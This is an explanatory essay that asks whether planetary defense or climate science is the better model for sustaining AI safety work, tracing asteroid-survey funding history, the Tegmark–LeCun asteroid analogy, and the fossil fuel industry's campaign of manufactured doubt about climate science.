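# Natural Hazards, Industry-Made Risks and the Limits of Analogies for AI Safety

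## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers everything from faults in products already on sale to the possibility that a future system, far more capable than any person, escapes human control and causes human extinction. Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously think it is decades away. If they are right, they need a way to keep researchers, funding and public trust while they work on a danger that may not appear within a single career.

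Two older fields, planetary defense and climate science, offer AI safety researchers a model. Planetary defense means finding and tracking the asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and, if needed, deflecting them. Both fields have studied slow or distant dangers for decades, but their political histories are very different. No company's product creates the asteroid hazard, and the search for asteroids has gone ahead on modest public budgets without industry opposition. Climate scientists traced their hazard largely to coal, oil and gas, and companies that sell those fuels paid for a long campaign against the science and the policy response. Some of the richest companies in the world build AI, so it matters which of the two histories AI safety researchers expect to repeat.

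### Four terms

An *exogenous hazard* is a danger that arises independently of human activity, such as an asteroid impact. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could kill everyone and how likely it is, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh separates these hazards from threats that people cause or contribute to. The first group includes asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and exploding stars, and the second includes climate change, nuclear war and AI. Natural pandemics fit this division less neatly. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts them in the second group because, although a germ may come from nature, its spread depends heavily on how people live with animals and with each other.

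An *industry-produced risk* is a danger that firms create through products or operations they profit from, such as global warming from fossil fuels. The term is narrower than "caused by humans". It excludes nuclear war, which would be a human act, because governments own the warheads and no firm's sales depend on firing them. With an industry-produced risk, somebody stands to lose money if society decides to deal with the danger.

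*Organised opposition* is a sustained, funded effort by an interest group to block a response to a risk or discredit the evidence for the risk. The fossil fuel campaign is the standard case. The term does not cover a single scientist who thinks a danger is overblown, even if he works for a company with a stake in the answer, or a firm that complains about a rule and then follows it.

Finally, a *sustaining tactic* is a way to keep work on a distant danger funded, staffed and credible over many years. In 2005, for example, the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. With a numerical target like that, astronomers can report their progress every year and point to any shortfall when they ask for a better telescope.

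### Two fields that lasted

Planetary defense consists mostly of tracking asteroids. Astronomers photograph the sky repeatedly, pick out the points of light that move, fit an orbit to each one and calculate where it will be decades from now. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker began a dedicated search at Palomar Observatory in California in 1973, and in 1998 NASA took on the goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. In 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit, in the first full-scale test of deflection. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, who cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that one of that size strikes in the coming century. That is reassuring only about large asteroids.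 The risk researcher Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh's review also cites, would start to worry about global catastrophe at 100 metres, and astronomers have tracked a far smaller share of the asteroids that size.

Climate science measures how the air, the oceans and the ice respond to greenhouse gases, and projects what further emissions would do. It is much older than AI safety. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much a change in carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements of the gas at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed the evidence for them ever since. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the IPCC's sixth assessment put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 2.5 and 4 °C. The field has lasted for more than a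 century even though the range for this central number is still wide and scholars disagree about whether the worst cases could threaten civilisation or the species.

### Why the precedents appeal

People who doubt that AI could threaten humanity often say that AI capable of doing so is too far off to worry about. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took roughly this position in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, saying that such AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a post, *Munk AI debate* (2023), that drew on both climate change and asteroids. He argued that nobody should be 99 percent sure that a given advance in AI is more than thirty years away, and that even thirty years counts as foreseeable. People who work on climate change, he noted, routinely talk about 2053 and 2100, and the climate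 would be worse today if nobody had funded renewable energy research more than thirty years ago. He added that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit in 2123, no one would object to calling it an existential threat.

Byrnes's meteor analogy supports the fairly modest conclusion that a danger can be real and worth preparing for while still far away. It does not show that AI is such a danger. In his example, astronomers have already found the meteor and know when it will arrive, whereas AI researchers have no comparable observation or date.

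They do not have an agreed date either. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, using a more demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100.

Someone who plans around the later date needs institutions that can outlive their founders, and asteroid surveys and the carbon dioxide record appear to be examples. A forty-year programme is less useful to someone who believes the earlier date, but they would still want to know who is likely to obstruct a short one.

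### Tegmark's asteroid and LeCun's reply

People also use the comparison more loosely, to say that AI is big and coming fast. Fortune (2023) reported Elon Musk saying that the technology will hit people "like an asteroid". Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, had developed the comparison much further that April.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared AI to a large asteroid heading for Earth. If half of astronomers gave the asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity, he wrote, one would expect an urgent programme to deflect it. He said that half of AI researchers had given AI at least that chance of causing human extinction, but that the most influential responses were denial, mockery and resignation. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the human level, with goals that differ from people's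 own.

In the rest of the essay, Tegmark restates the usual objections as remarks about the asteroid to show their weakness. For instance, some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from bias, job losses or surveillance. Tegmark replies that he wants more attention to all of those, but that nobody would refuse to discuss an actual incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

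Tegmark's 10 percent comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, so it was broader than his wording suggests. Fewer than a fifth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. The figure is also based on the respondents' opinions, unlike an asteroid's odds of impact, which are based on an orbit that any observatory can recalculate.

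The asteroid in the best-known version of the comparison is not much like a real one. Tegmark took it from *Don't Look Up*, Adam McKay's 2021 film, and in a separate interview with TIME he called the film an excellent picture of where AI is heading if the asteroid stands for superintelligence. The object in the film is actually a comet, though Tegmark calls it an asteroid. Scientists have a workable plan to deflect it, but the plan loses out to lobbyists, political convenience and people who would rather keep the comet because it is valuable. McKay meant this as a satire on the response to climate change, as Tegmark points out. McKay had to add lobbyists and a commercial value, which real comets and asteroids have not had, before his comet could stand in for greenhouse gases.

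Tegmark notes that most AI researchers, including those who work on safety and ethics, get money directly or indirectly from large technology companies, and that a race between developers makes it hard for their leaders to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure. But he attributes much of the denial of AI risk to ordinary cognitive biases, such as the difficulty people have in picturing exponential change.

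Yann LeCun, then at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He rejects the picture of AI as something on its way towards Earth. In an interview with Rudyard Griffiths published by The Hub, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will not "just emerge". He argued that people will have to build it deliberately, so "we have agency in building it", and that they will not build it if they cannot make it safe.

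The first half of this is surely right. An asteroid arrives whether or not anyone wants it, while an AI system exists because a group of people spent a lot of money to build it. The second half is a prediction about how those people will behave, and it depends on who "we" are. If humanity as a whole made the decision, knowing the risks, LeCun's confidence would be easier to share. In practice the decision falls first to companies that expect to earn money from the system and worry that rivals might build it sooner. As Tegmark had already put it, "No player can pause alone." Because people make AI, they could decide to stop, which they can't do with an asteroid, but some of them also have a reason to continue.

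Tegmark and LeCun were opponents in the Toronto debate on 22 June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Tegmark argued for it with Yoshua Bengio, another 2018 Turing laureate, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

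Byrnes, in *Munk AI debate*, noticed that some of the disagreement concerned what to assume about the human response. LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people will solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire. Fires seldom spread through whole cities nowadays, thanks to fire departments and building codes, so an outside observer can fairly say that the spread of fire is not a big problem. The fire chief has to treat it as an extremely serious one, all the time, or the observer will stop being right. (Byrnes uses the word "exogenous" here for a response that one takes as given. In the definition above it describes the hazard.)

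Byrnes thought this was a minor source of confusion that night, and it did not apply to Mitchell, who denied that there was any such risk in the foreseeable future. It matters more for the comparison with older fields. Someone who takes the response as given need not ask who might obstruct it, but if people still have to decide on the response, pay for it and carry it out, a powerful group that opposes it becomes part of the risk. Even with large asteroids, we have reassuring odds only because astronomers spent decades checking instead of assuming we were safe.

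### What an analogy can support

People who argue by analogy list features that a familiar case shares with a less familiar one, and conclude that the two probably share a further feature. Planetary defense deals with a rare and possibly fatal danger, began long before any disaster, and has kept its funding. AI safety also deals with an unprecedented and possibly fatal danger, and its advocates also want to begin early. People who draw the analogy conclude that AI safety can keep its funding by similar means.

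A difference between the two cases weakens the argument only if it is relevant to the conclusion. This usually means that a feature missing from the second case helped produce the result in the first. Pointing out a difference is never enough on its own, because any two cases differ in some way. For example, asteroids are made of rock and AI is software, but that difference is irrelevant to funding.

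The same difference can therefore invalidate one conclusion without affecting another. Tegmark's main claim is that a 10 percent chance of extinction calls for an urgent response. The source of the danger doesn't affect that claim, because a one-in-ten chance of dying is just as bad when it comes from a company as when it comes from space. LeCun can still object that human control over AI makes the real chance far lower than 10 percent, but he would then be disputing Tegmark's number, and the analogy would still hold if that number were right.

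The hope that AI safety could develop as planetary defense did, slowly and with little opposition, is more open to doubt. No company loses sales when astronomers find another asteroid. A company that trains AI models might well lose sales if outside testers found that its newest model was dangerous, and it might lose far more if a government acted on the finding. It therefore has a motive to oppose such testing and regulation that nobody has in the asteroid case. But companies may not act on that motive, and astronomers may have met little opposition for another reason, such as how little their search costs anyone. The claim that needs testing is that AI safety will meet more opposition because AI, unlike asteroids, has producers.

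## Why did no industry fight the search for asteroids?

The search for asteroids doesn't require any company to stop selling a product or change how it makes one, whatever astronomers find. Astronomers need telescopes, cameras, computers and salaries, and taxpayers pay for most of these. If the astronomers find nothing dangerous, nobody else has to do anything. If they find an object on course for Earth, governments will have to pay for a mission to deflect it.

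The search has also cost little. In the early 1990s David Morrison of NASA and an international team proposed a survey called Spaceguard, with six telescopes spaced around the world. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro reported the team's estimate that $300 million would be enough to catalogue more than 95 percent of the threatening objects at least a kilometre wide within 30 years. NASA started with less, spending between $3 million and $5 million a year on the search for about twelve years from 1998, or little more than a cent per American each year. Employees at NASA headquarters spent roughly three times as much on travel. Some organisations gained from the search, since NASA paid for observing time and later for spacecraft.

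Nobody produces the asteroid hazard, and responding to it costs companies little. Both were true from the start, so the surveys alone can't show which was the reason industry stayed out.

### A law without money

The search was poorly funded even though no industry opposed it. When Congress set the 140-metre target in 2005, it gave NASA a 2020 deadline but no money for the work. Casey Dreier, who heads space policy at The Planetary Society, an advocacy group, reports in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019) that for the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, about 0.02 percent of its budget. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40 percent of the objects, and NASA could no longer meet the deadline.

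Legislators responded to frightening events. They asked for a survey in 1994, the year Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and they passed the 2005 law a year after astronomers discovered Apophis, an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a real chance of hitting Earth. But they mostly gave instructions, and spending stayed at about $4 million a year.

NASA's spending on the asteroid threat rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, about 42 times as much. Nobody had come up with a new argument for it in the meantime, and people already knew that a large impact would be terrible, so Dreier looks for the cause of the increase in NASA's other plans.

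In 2010 the White House cancelled Constellation, an over-budget programme to return astronauts to the Moon, and considered sending them to a near-Earth asteroid instead. In the same budget request, it asked for about $20 million to look for asteroids, up from $3.8 million the year before. NASA said the objects it found might serve as "destinations and resources" for exploration. In its 2014 request, NASA asked to double the funding to $40 million. By then it wanted to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and it first had to find a suitable one.

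Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for the second increase when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The meteor can therefore at most have helped the increase through Congress, as a near miss that showed the danger to be real without causing the full disaster.

The largest jump in funding came with DART, the spacecraft that hit Dimorphos. Congress began paying for it before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects this had a lot to do with the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission. The laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own lined up, so DART would keep its engineers employed.

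Dreier's case rests on a few funding increases at one agency, and it is easy to find a pattern in the timing of so few. NASA did give the human spaceflight reason itself, in documents it sent to Congress, but the evidence about the Maryland laboratory is more circumstantial. Dreier also credits a 2010 report by the National Research Council. The 2005 law probably helped more than the budgets of the time suggest, since NASA later justified a space telescope by the target that Congress had set. Still, the field spent years with a legal mandate, an agreed danger and no organised opponent, and got almost no funding because few people with money to spend cared very much.

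### Rivals for the same money

Planetary defense did have competitors inside NASA. Its advocates spent years trying to fund NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to find the 140-metre objects. They entered it in NASA's Discovery programme, a contest between proposals for planetary science missions. It reached the final stage, but NASA never chose it. A telescope meant mainly for protection struggled to compete with missions designed purely for science, and NEO Surveyor moved forward only after NASA gave planetary defense its own budget line.

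Some critics also complained that asteroid hunting was not really science, according to *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, a review in The Space Review of NASA's official history of the field. The historians reply that it is a public service like weather forecasting, which few people object to the government providing. The review appeared in August 2022, shortly after NASA proposed a sharp cut to NEO Surveyor that would delay its launch by at least two years.

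These rivals wanted the money for other missions and had nothing to gain from persuading the public that asteroids are harmless, so none of them fits the definition of organised opposition. But a two-year delay leaves the same objects undiscovered whatever the motive.

The most recent budgets were a harder test of the field's support. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science spending by 47 percent for the 2026 budget year. Yet the request in NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) included $304.2 million for planetary defense, slightly more than the $296.7 million it had in 2024. Congress then rejected nearly all of the proposed cuts and gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested, as Jack Kiraly reported in *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026).

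In April 2026, the White House again proposed cutting NASA's science budget, this time by 46 percent for 2027. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (2026), Dreier counted 53 missions that the cut would probably end, but NEO Surveyor was not among them. The following month, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that a congressional committee had backed $283.7 million to keep the telescope's launch on schedule. The effect on the rest of planetary defense is harder to tell because NASA left the previous year's amounts out of its request. In *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026), the House Science Committee said that it could not compare the two years below the level of NASA's main accounts.

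Asteroid work is still vulnerable to budget cuts. The White House's 2026 request would have cancelled OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft on its way to study Apophis, but Congress found $20 million for it. Dreier's explanation for the asteroid work that was spared is that the White House kept the science missions that were close to launch. It also kept Dragonfly, a craft that will fly around Saturn's moon Titan, and the Roman Space Telescope, neither of which protects anybody.

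In a plan published in 2025, NASA projected that planetary defense spending would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, because by then it will have paid for most of NEO Surveyor. If nobody funds a successor, the field could lose more than three-quarters of its budget in a year without anyone opposing it.

### The price of a life

*Existential AI risk* (2025), by the economist Judith Chevalier, estimates how little this is compared with what governments spend on other dangers. The paper responds to another economist, Charles Jones, who had argued that society should spend a substantial fraction of GDP on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Jones based his argument on the value of a statistical life, roughly the sum that US regulators will accept as the cost of preventing one expected death. Chevalier doubted that governments spend this way when a danger threatens everybody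 at once, and she used asteroids to check.

She starts with the annual chance of a collision that would be fatal to the United States or a large part of it. The chance that an asteroid big enough to risk the collapse of civilisation hits Earth is about 1 in 700,000 a year. For a smaller "city-killer", it is about 1 in 20,000. She multiplies the second number by 0.02, because the United States covers about 2 percent of Earth's surface, and adds the result to the first to get 2.4 in a million per year.

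Chevalier then guesses that NASA's recent work has permanently halved that risk. Over ten years this is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000. She puts the cost at $3 billion, which she considers generous, and takes a population of 340 million:

$3 billion ÷ (340 million × 0.000012) ≈ $735,000 per expected life saved.

She rounds this to $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark that Jones used. The calculation assumes constant returns, meaning each extra dollar buys as much safety as the last. Chevalier notes that the implied value of a life would be higher if returns diminish, if DART worked better than its planners expected, or if the estimate included the continuing cost of monitoring. She still thinks spending is probably low.

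Some of her other assumptions matter more. By adding the two probabilities, she treats a city-killer as though it would kill all 340 million Americans. Leaving out the city-killers raises the result to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark.

The baseline is a more serious problem. A chance of 1 in 700,000 a year is about 1 in 7,000 a century, but ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century for asteroids wider than a kilometre. The estimates probably differ because astronomers have now tracked almost all asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit. They did much of that work before 2015, when Chevalier's accounting begins, on a few million dollars a year. The billions spent since then may have removed far less risk than she assumes, and if they removed a tenth as much, the shortfall disappears.

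The estimate is therefore too uncertain to prove that the United States underspends on asteroids today. If anything, it makes the early neglect look worse. NASA achieved much of the fall in estimated risk, from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 120,000, by spending about $50 million over twelve years, and hardly anyone in government pushed for faster progress during that time.

Chevalier finds the low spending puzzling because the public likes asteroid defense. She cites a Pew Research Center poll but gets its results slightly wrong, writing that 60 percent of adults thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority and that 9 percent thought NASA should not do it. Kennedy and Tyson (2023), in *Americans’ Views of Space*, asked 10,329 adults to rate each of NASA's tasks separately. Sixty percent called monitoring asteroids "a top priority", a rating they could also give to other tasks, and 30 percent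 called it an important but lower priority. Seven percent said it should not be too important, and 2 percent said NASA should not do it at all. Fewer people therefore opposed it than Chevalier suggests, but the support was also less intense.

Such support does little to decide funding. In the same poll, just 12 percent of respondents called sending astronauts to the Moon a top priority, yet for 2026 Congress gave NASA's programme for human exploration of the Moon and Mars about 26 times as much money as NEO Surveyor.

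Kennedy and Tyson also asked about monitoring the Earth's climate, a similar job done by the same agency. Monitoring asteroids was a top priority for 64 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans. For climate, the figures were 69 and 30 percent. The fossil fuel campaign is one possible cause of the partisan split over climate, though a poll can't establish that.

### Sagan's objection and the bomb designers

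The most serious critics of planetary defense were astronomers. Sagan and Ostro wanted the survey and thought it reasonable value for the money, but they opposed building the means to deflect an asteroid before anyone had found one that needed deflecting.

Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto it. With two colleagues, they calculated that explosions with a total yield of about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. Once a survey had catalogued the estimated 2,000 objects about a kilometre across, a suitable one might turn up within a few years. They knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation. They compared this danger with the chance of a natural impact on that scale, which they put at one in a few thousand per century.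 A survey would probably give decades of warning, so humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting to build deflection technology. Building it early would mean trusting that no future government would be led by another Hitler.

Sagan also took the argument to the public. Skeptic magazine recounts how he told Parade's millions of readers about the people of Camarina in ancient Sicily, who drained a marsh to improve their health and then discovered that it had been keeping out their enemies.

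In *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB stands for "small solar system body"), a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge replies to this worry by arguing that aiming an asteroid at Earth is much harder than deflecting one away. A defender can send the asteroid almost anywhere else in space, but an attacker has to hit one small planet. The asteroid would also take months or longer to arrive, which gives other countries time to push it away again. A government with nuclear weapons already has faster and more precise weapons than an asteroid.

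This argument seems right about governments that want to win wars, but it is a weaker answer to Sagan and Ostro's fear of a leader who simply wants destruction. The Founders Pledge researcher replies that such a leader could find cheaper methods, such as a contagious biological weapon, which is plausible but not reassuring.

Whether or not they were right, Sagan and Ostro objected on principle and stood to gain nothing by it. They did not dispute the hazard, and they asked to delay one part of the response. DART's engineers later deflected an asteroid without a nuclear explosion, which avoids conflict with the treaties against nuclear weapons in space, but Sagan and Ostro said that their argument applied to other methods as well.

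The people with an obvious interest in asteroids supported action against them. The Cold War had just ended, and Sagan and Ostro observed that nuclear defence against asteroids appealed to parts of the defence establishment "at a time of declining budgets and changing missions". Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, held a three-day workshop on intercepting asteroids. According to Sagan and Ostro, nobody there clearly said that the technology might itself be dangerous. Time's *Look Out*, from the early 1990s, included the complaint that weapons scientists were using the threat as "an excuse for revitalizing their jobs".

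Money could have distorted the asteroid debate, but in the opposite direction from the climate debate. Weapons laboratories and spacecraft builders profit from fear of asteroids, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and their calls for a bigger programme deserve some suspicion. Their financial interest also helps to explain why the field won support in Congress once it had something to build.

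### Satellites in the way

SpaceX became the nearest thing to an industrial opponent of the asteroid search in May 2019, when it launched the first batch of satellites for Starlink, its internet service. Satellites in low orbit reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks across astronomers' images. The streaks are worst at twilight, when the ground is dark but the Sun still lights the satellites overhead. Astronomers have to search at twilight for asteroids that approach from inside the Earth's orbit, because these appear close to the Sun in the sky.

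Mróz, Otarola and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the SpaceX Starlink Satellites on the Zwicky Transient Facility Survey*, searched almost two years of images from a survey telescope at Palomar and found 5,301 streaks that matched the predicted paths of Starlink satellites. Fewer than 0.5 percent of twilight images had a streak in late 2019, but 18 percent did by August 2021. The researchers expected nearly every twilight image to have one when the network reached about 10,000 satellites.

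These percentages make the damage sound worse than it was. One streak hides about 0.04 percent of the image, and Mróz and colleagues concluded that the satellites were not yet strongly affecting the telescope's work. But they warned that counting lost pixels misses some of the harm, such as the chance that a streak covers an asteroid the first time it appears.

Asteroid specialists worry that satellite megaconstellations might interfere with their searches, but they disagree about how much. In a survey of 34 of them, reported by Stefanie Waldek in *Asteroid hunters worry megaconstellations might interfere with planetary defense*, all were at least slightly concerned and 24 percent were extremely concerned. Eric Christensen, who ran the Catalina Sky Survey, one of the two most productive asteroid searches, estimated that a complete Starlink network would lower the survey's detection efficiency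 by "a few tenths of a percent". NEO Surveyor will avoid much of the interference because it will operate in space.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is more exposed to satellite trails, since its very large camera can pick up much fainter objects. In simulations with about 40,000 satellites, trails appeared in about 10 percent of all its images and in most of those taken at twilight, according to Rubin Observatory's *Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2022).

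Companies and governments now plan to launch far more than that. By April 2026 their plans totaled roughly 1.7 million satellites, according to a count by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell reported in Live Science's *The night sky could get three times brighter as new satellites launch*. Many of these will probably never fly. The article also reports a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which Olivier Hainaut of the European Southern Observatory calculated that even 60,000 fairly dim satellites could spoil 6 to 15 percent of the Rubin camera's field of view. He recommends keeping the total below 100,000.

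Satellite companies don't produce the asteroid hazard and have no reason to deny it. Their satellites harm the search by accident, and some companies have tried to limit the harm. SpaceX fitted its satellites with visors that made them 4.6 times fainter, by Mróz and colleagues' measurements. But these efforts are mostly voluntary. The Rubin Observatory notes that no regulation limits how much visible light a satellite may reflect, and that most commercial satellites in low orbit are, at least some of the time, brighter than astronomers recommend.

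Making satellites darker is only a nuisance for an internet company, because it sells a radio signal. A start-up called Reflect Orbital plans to put giant mirrors in orbit and sell sunlight at night, so it can't darken its satellites without giving up its product. Hainaut calculated that 50,000 of these mirrors, close to the company's ambition for 2035, could make the night sky three times as bright and the Rubin camera's images worthless. If a government limited the brightness of satellites to protect the search for asteroids, Reflect Orbital would have a strong reason to fight the rule, even though it has nothing to do with the asteroids.

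## When and why did industry turn against climate science?

For most of its history, climate science had no more organised opposition than the search for asteroids. No industry coalition formed to fight the research in the 92 years between Arrhenius's calculation and the founding of the IPCC.

Oil companies did some of the research themselves. In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's top managers on the greenhouse effect, and by the early 1980s Exxon's scientists were building climate models with academic colleagues. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) traces awareness of global warming to the 1950s at the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil and gas trade association, to the 1960s in the coal industry, and to the 1970s at General Motors and Ford.

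The Global Climate Coalition began in 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers. Its founding members included coal, electricity, oil, gas and car companies, according to The Intercept (2022). It was one of several industry coalitions that opposed mandatory cuts in emissions. In *Advocating inaction*, the sociologist Robert Brulle (2022) writes that these groups formed after climate change became a political issue in the late 1980s.

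Companies had known about the danger for years, but they turned against climate science when limits on emissions had just become a realistic prospect. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The following year they set up the IPCC, and the NASA scientist James Hansen presented his projections of global warming to the US Congress. The Intercept reports that industries that emit greenhouse gases feared governments would target them next.

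The threat of regulation is therefore the most likely trigger. But the same events also put global warming in the news, so companies might have been reacting to bad publicity instead. The dates fit both explanations, though later lobbying figures help distinguish between them.

### The 1980 booklet

The American Petroleum Institute (API) was already playing down global warming in August 1980, in a policy booklet called *Two Energy Futures* that Ben Franta, a historian of science, later found in an archive. DeSmog (2021), a climate news site, reported that the API acknowledged in the booklet that carbon dioxide was a "pollutant" but cast doubt on its role in warming by misrepresenting what Carl Sagan and other prominent scientists had said.

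In *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming*, Franta argues that the American Petroleum Institute was spreading false and misleading information almost a decade earlier than historians had thought. This counters fossil fuel representatives' argument that the industry bore little blame for the lack of climate policy in the 1980s because nobody ran a disinformation campaign before 1989.

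The booklet makes it hard to believe that the oil industry was neutral until 1988, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that regulation was the trigger. The API wrote the booklet to influence national energy policy and used it to argue for decades of growth in coal, oil and gas production, so the API already had money at stake in a government decision. But no government was about to limit carbon dioxide in 1980, and a booklet is a much smaller effort than a permanent coalition. Companies probably had the motive all along and organised when governments looked likely to act.

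### The tobacco model

In December 1953 the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because new studies had linked smoking to cancer. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and the next month they took out advertisements in hundreds of newspapers, saying that scientists disagreed about the link and promising to pay for research into it. For decades afterwards they told smokers that the question was still open, and in 1969 someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a memo.

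*Manufactured doubt* is the deliberate exaggeration of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. It is much easier than winning a scientific argument, since a company only has to persuade people that experts still disagree. There is nearly always some real uncertainty to exaggerate. For example, climate scientists still give a wide range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, although the whole range is well above zero.

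Exxon's public affairs strategy, according to a 1988 internal memo, was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions regarding the potential enhanced greenhouse effect". At least one prominent person worked on both tobacco and climate change. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had overseen a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that began publishing doubts about global warming in 1989.

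The Global Climate Coalition contested the science, but Brulle found that it also commissioned economic studies, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians. In its first year it paid for an analysis of what a 20 percent cut in carbon emissions would cost Americans. The coalition's budget was between $500,000 and $2 million a year, according to Grist, an environmental news outlet. That is less than NASA spent each year on its early search for asteroids, although the coalition's members had large budgets of their own.

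In 1998 the API drew up a communications plan with people from Exxon, Chevron and several think tanks. Governments had just agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The planners proposed to recruit scientists, brief journalists and send material to schools. They wrote that they would achieve "victory" when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become part of the conventional wisdom. The New York Times obtained the plan and reported on it that April. It is unclear how much of it the API carried out.

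Companies also funded think tanks, which could make the same arguments and look more independent. In 2004 the Cato Institute, which ExxonMobil funded, claimed in a report that the scientists who expected global cooling "had the upper hand" thirty years earlier. Supran and colleagues cite a review of scientific papers published between 1965 and 1977, which found that only about 14 percent anticipated cooling.

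Cato is a libertarian institute and might well have opposed limits on carbon without Exxon's money. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, describe a strong ideological element in the opposition to climate policy, some of which comes from people who dislike government regulation in general. Industry could help fund allies who already held these views.

Like oil companies, large parts of the US electricity industry promoted doubt about climate change and later tried to delay action, according to The 2035 Initiative's *Electric utilities misled the public on climate change for decades*. The utilities that own the most fossil fuel assets today were the most active in both.

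In 2021 activists secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, discussing the company's past. DeSmog's *In Their Own Words* (2021) quotes him as saying, "Did we aggressively fight against some of the science? Yes." He added that the company had joined "shadow groups" to work against some of the early efforts. Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said McCoy's comments did not represent the company's position.

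### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Supran and colleagues tested how well Exxon had privately understood global warming. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for projections of future temperature and found 16, in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of these projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

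The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They called a projection accurate if uncertainty alone could explain the gap between predicted and actual rates of warming. Ten of the 16 passed (63 percent). Some documents gave high, low and central scenarios, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed (83 percent). In a second test, which allowed for wrong assumptions about future greenhouse gas levels, 75 percent passed by either count.

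Exxon's scientists projected an average of 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with an average of 0.19 °C across 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming the temperature will stay the same. The Exxon projections averaged 67 percent, while Hansen's projections from 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

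Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable against natural climate variation. In documents from 1979 to 1985, they typically put the date around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect. In 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying publicly that scientific uncertainties limited anyone's ability to measure the human role.

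ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it "knew" and misled people. It says that its critics have recast well-intended internal debates as a disinformation campaign, and that its scientists published their research openly. The company is right that it did not keep the physics secret, since five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers. But few members of the public read such papers, and the company told the public something different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been reporting such predictions for more than twenty years.

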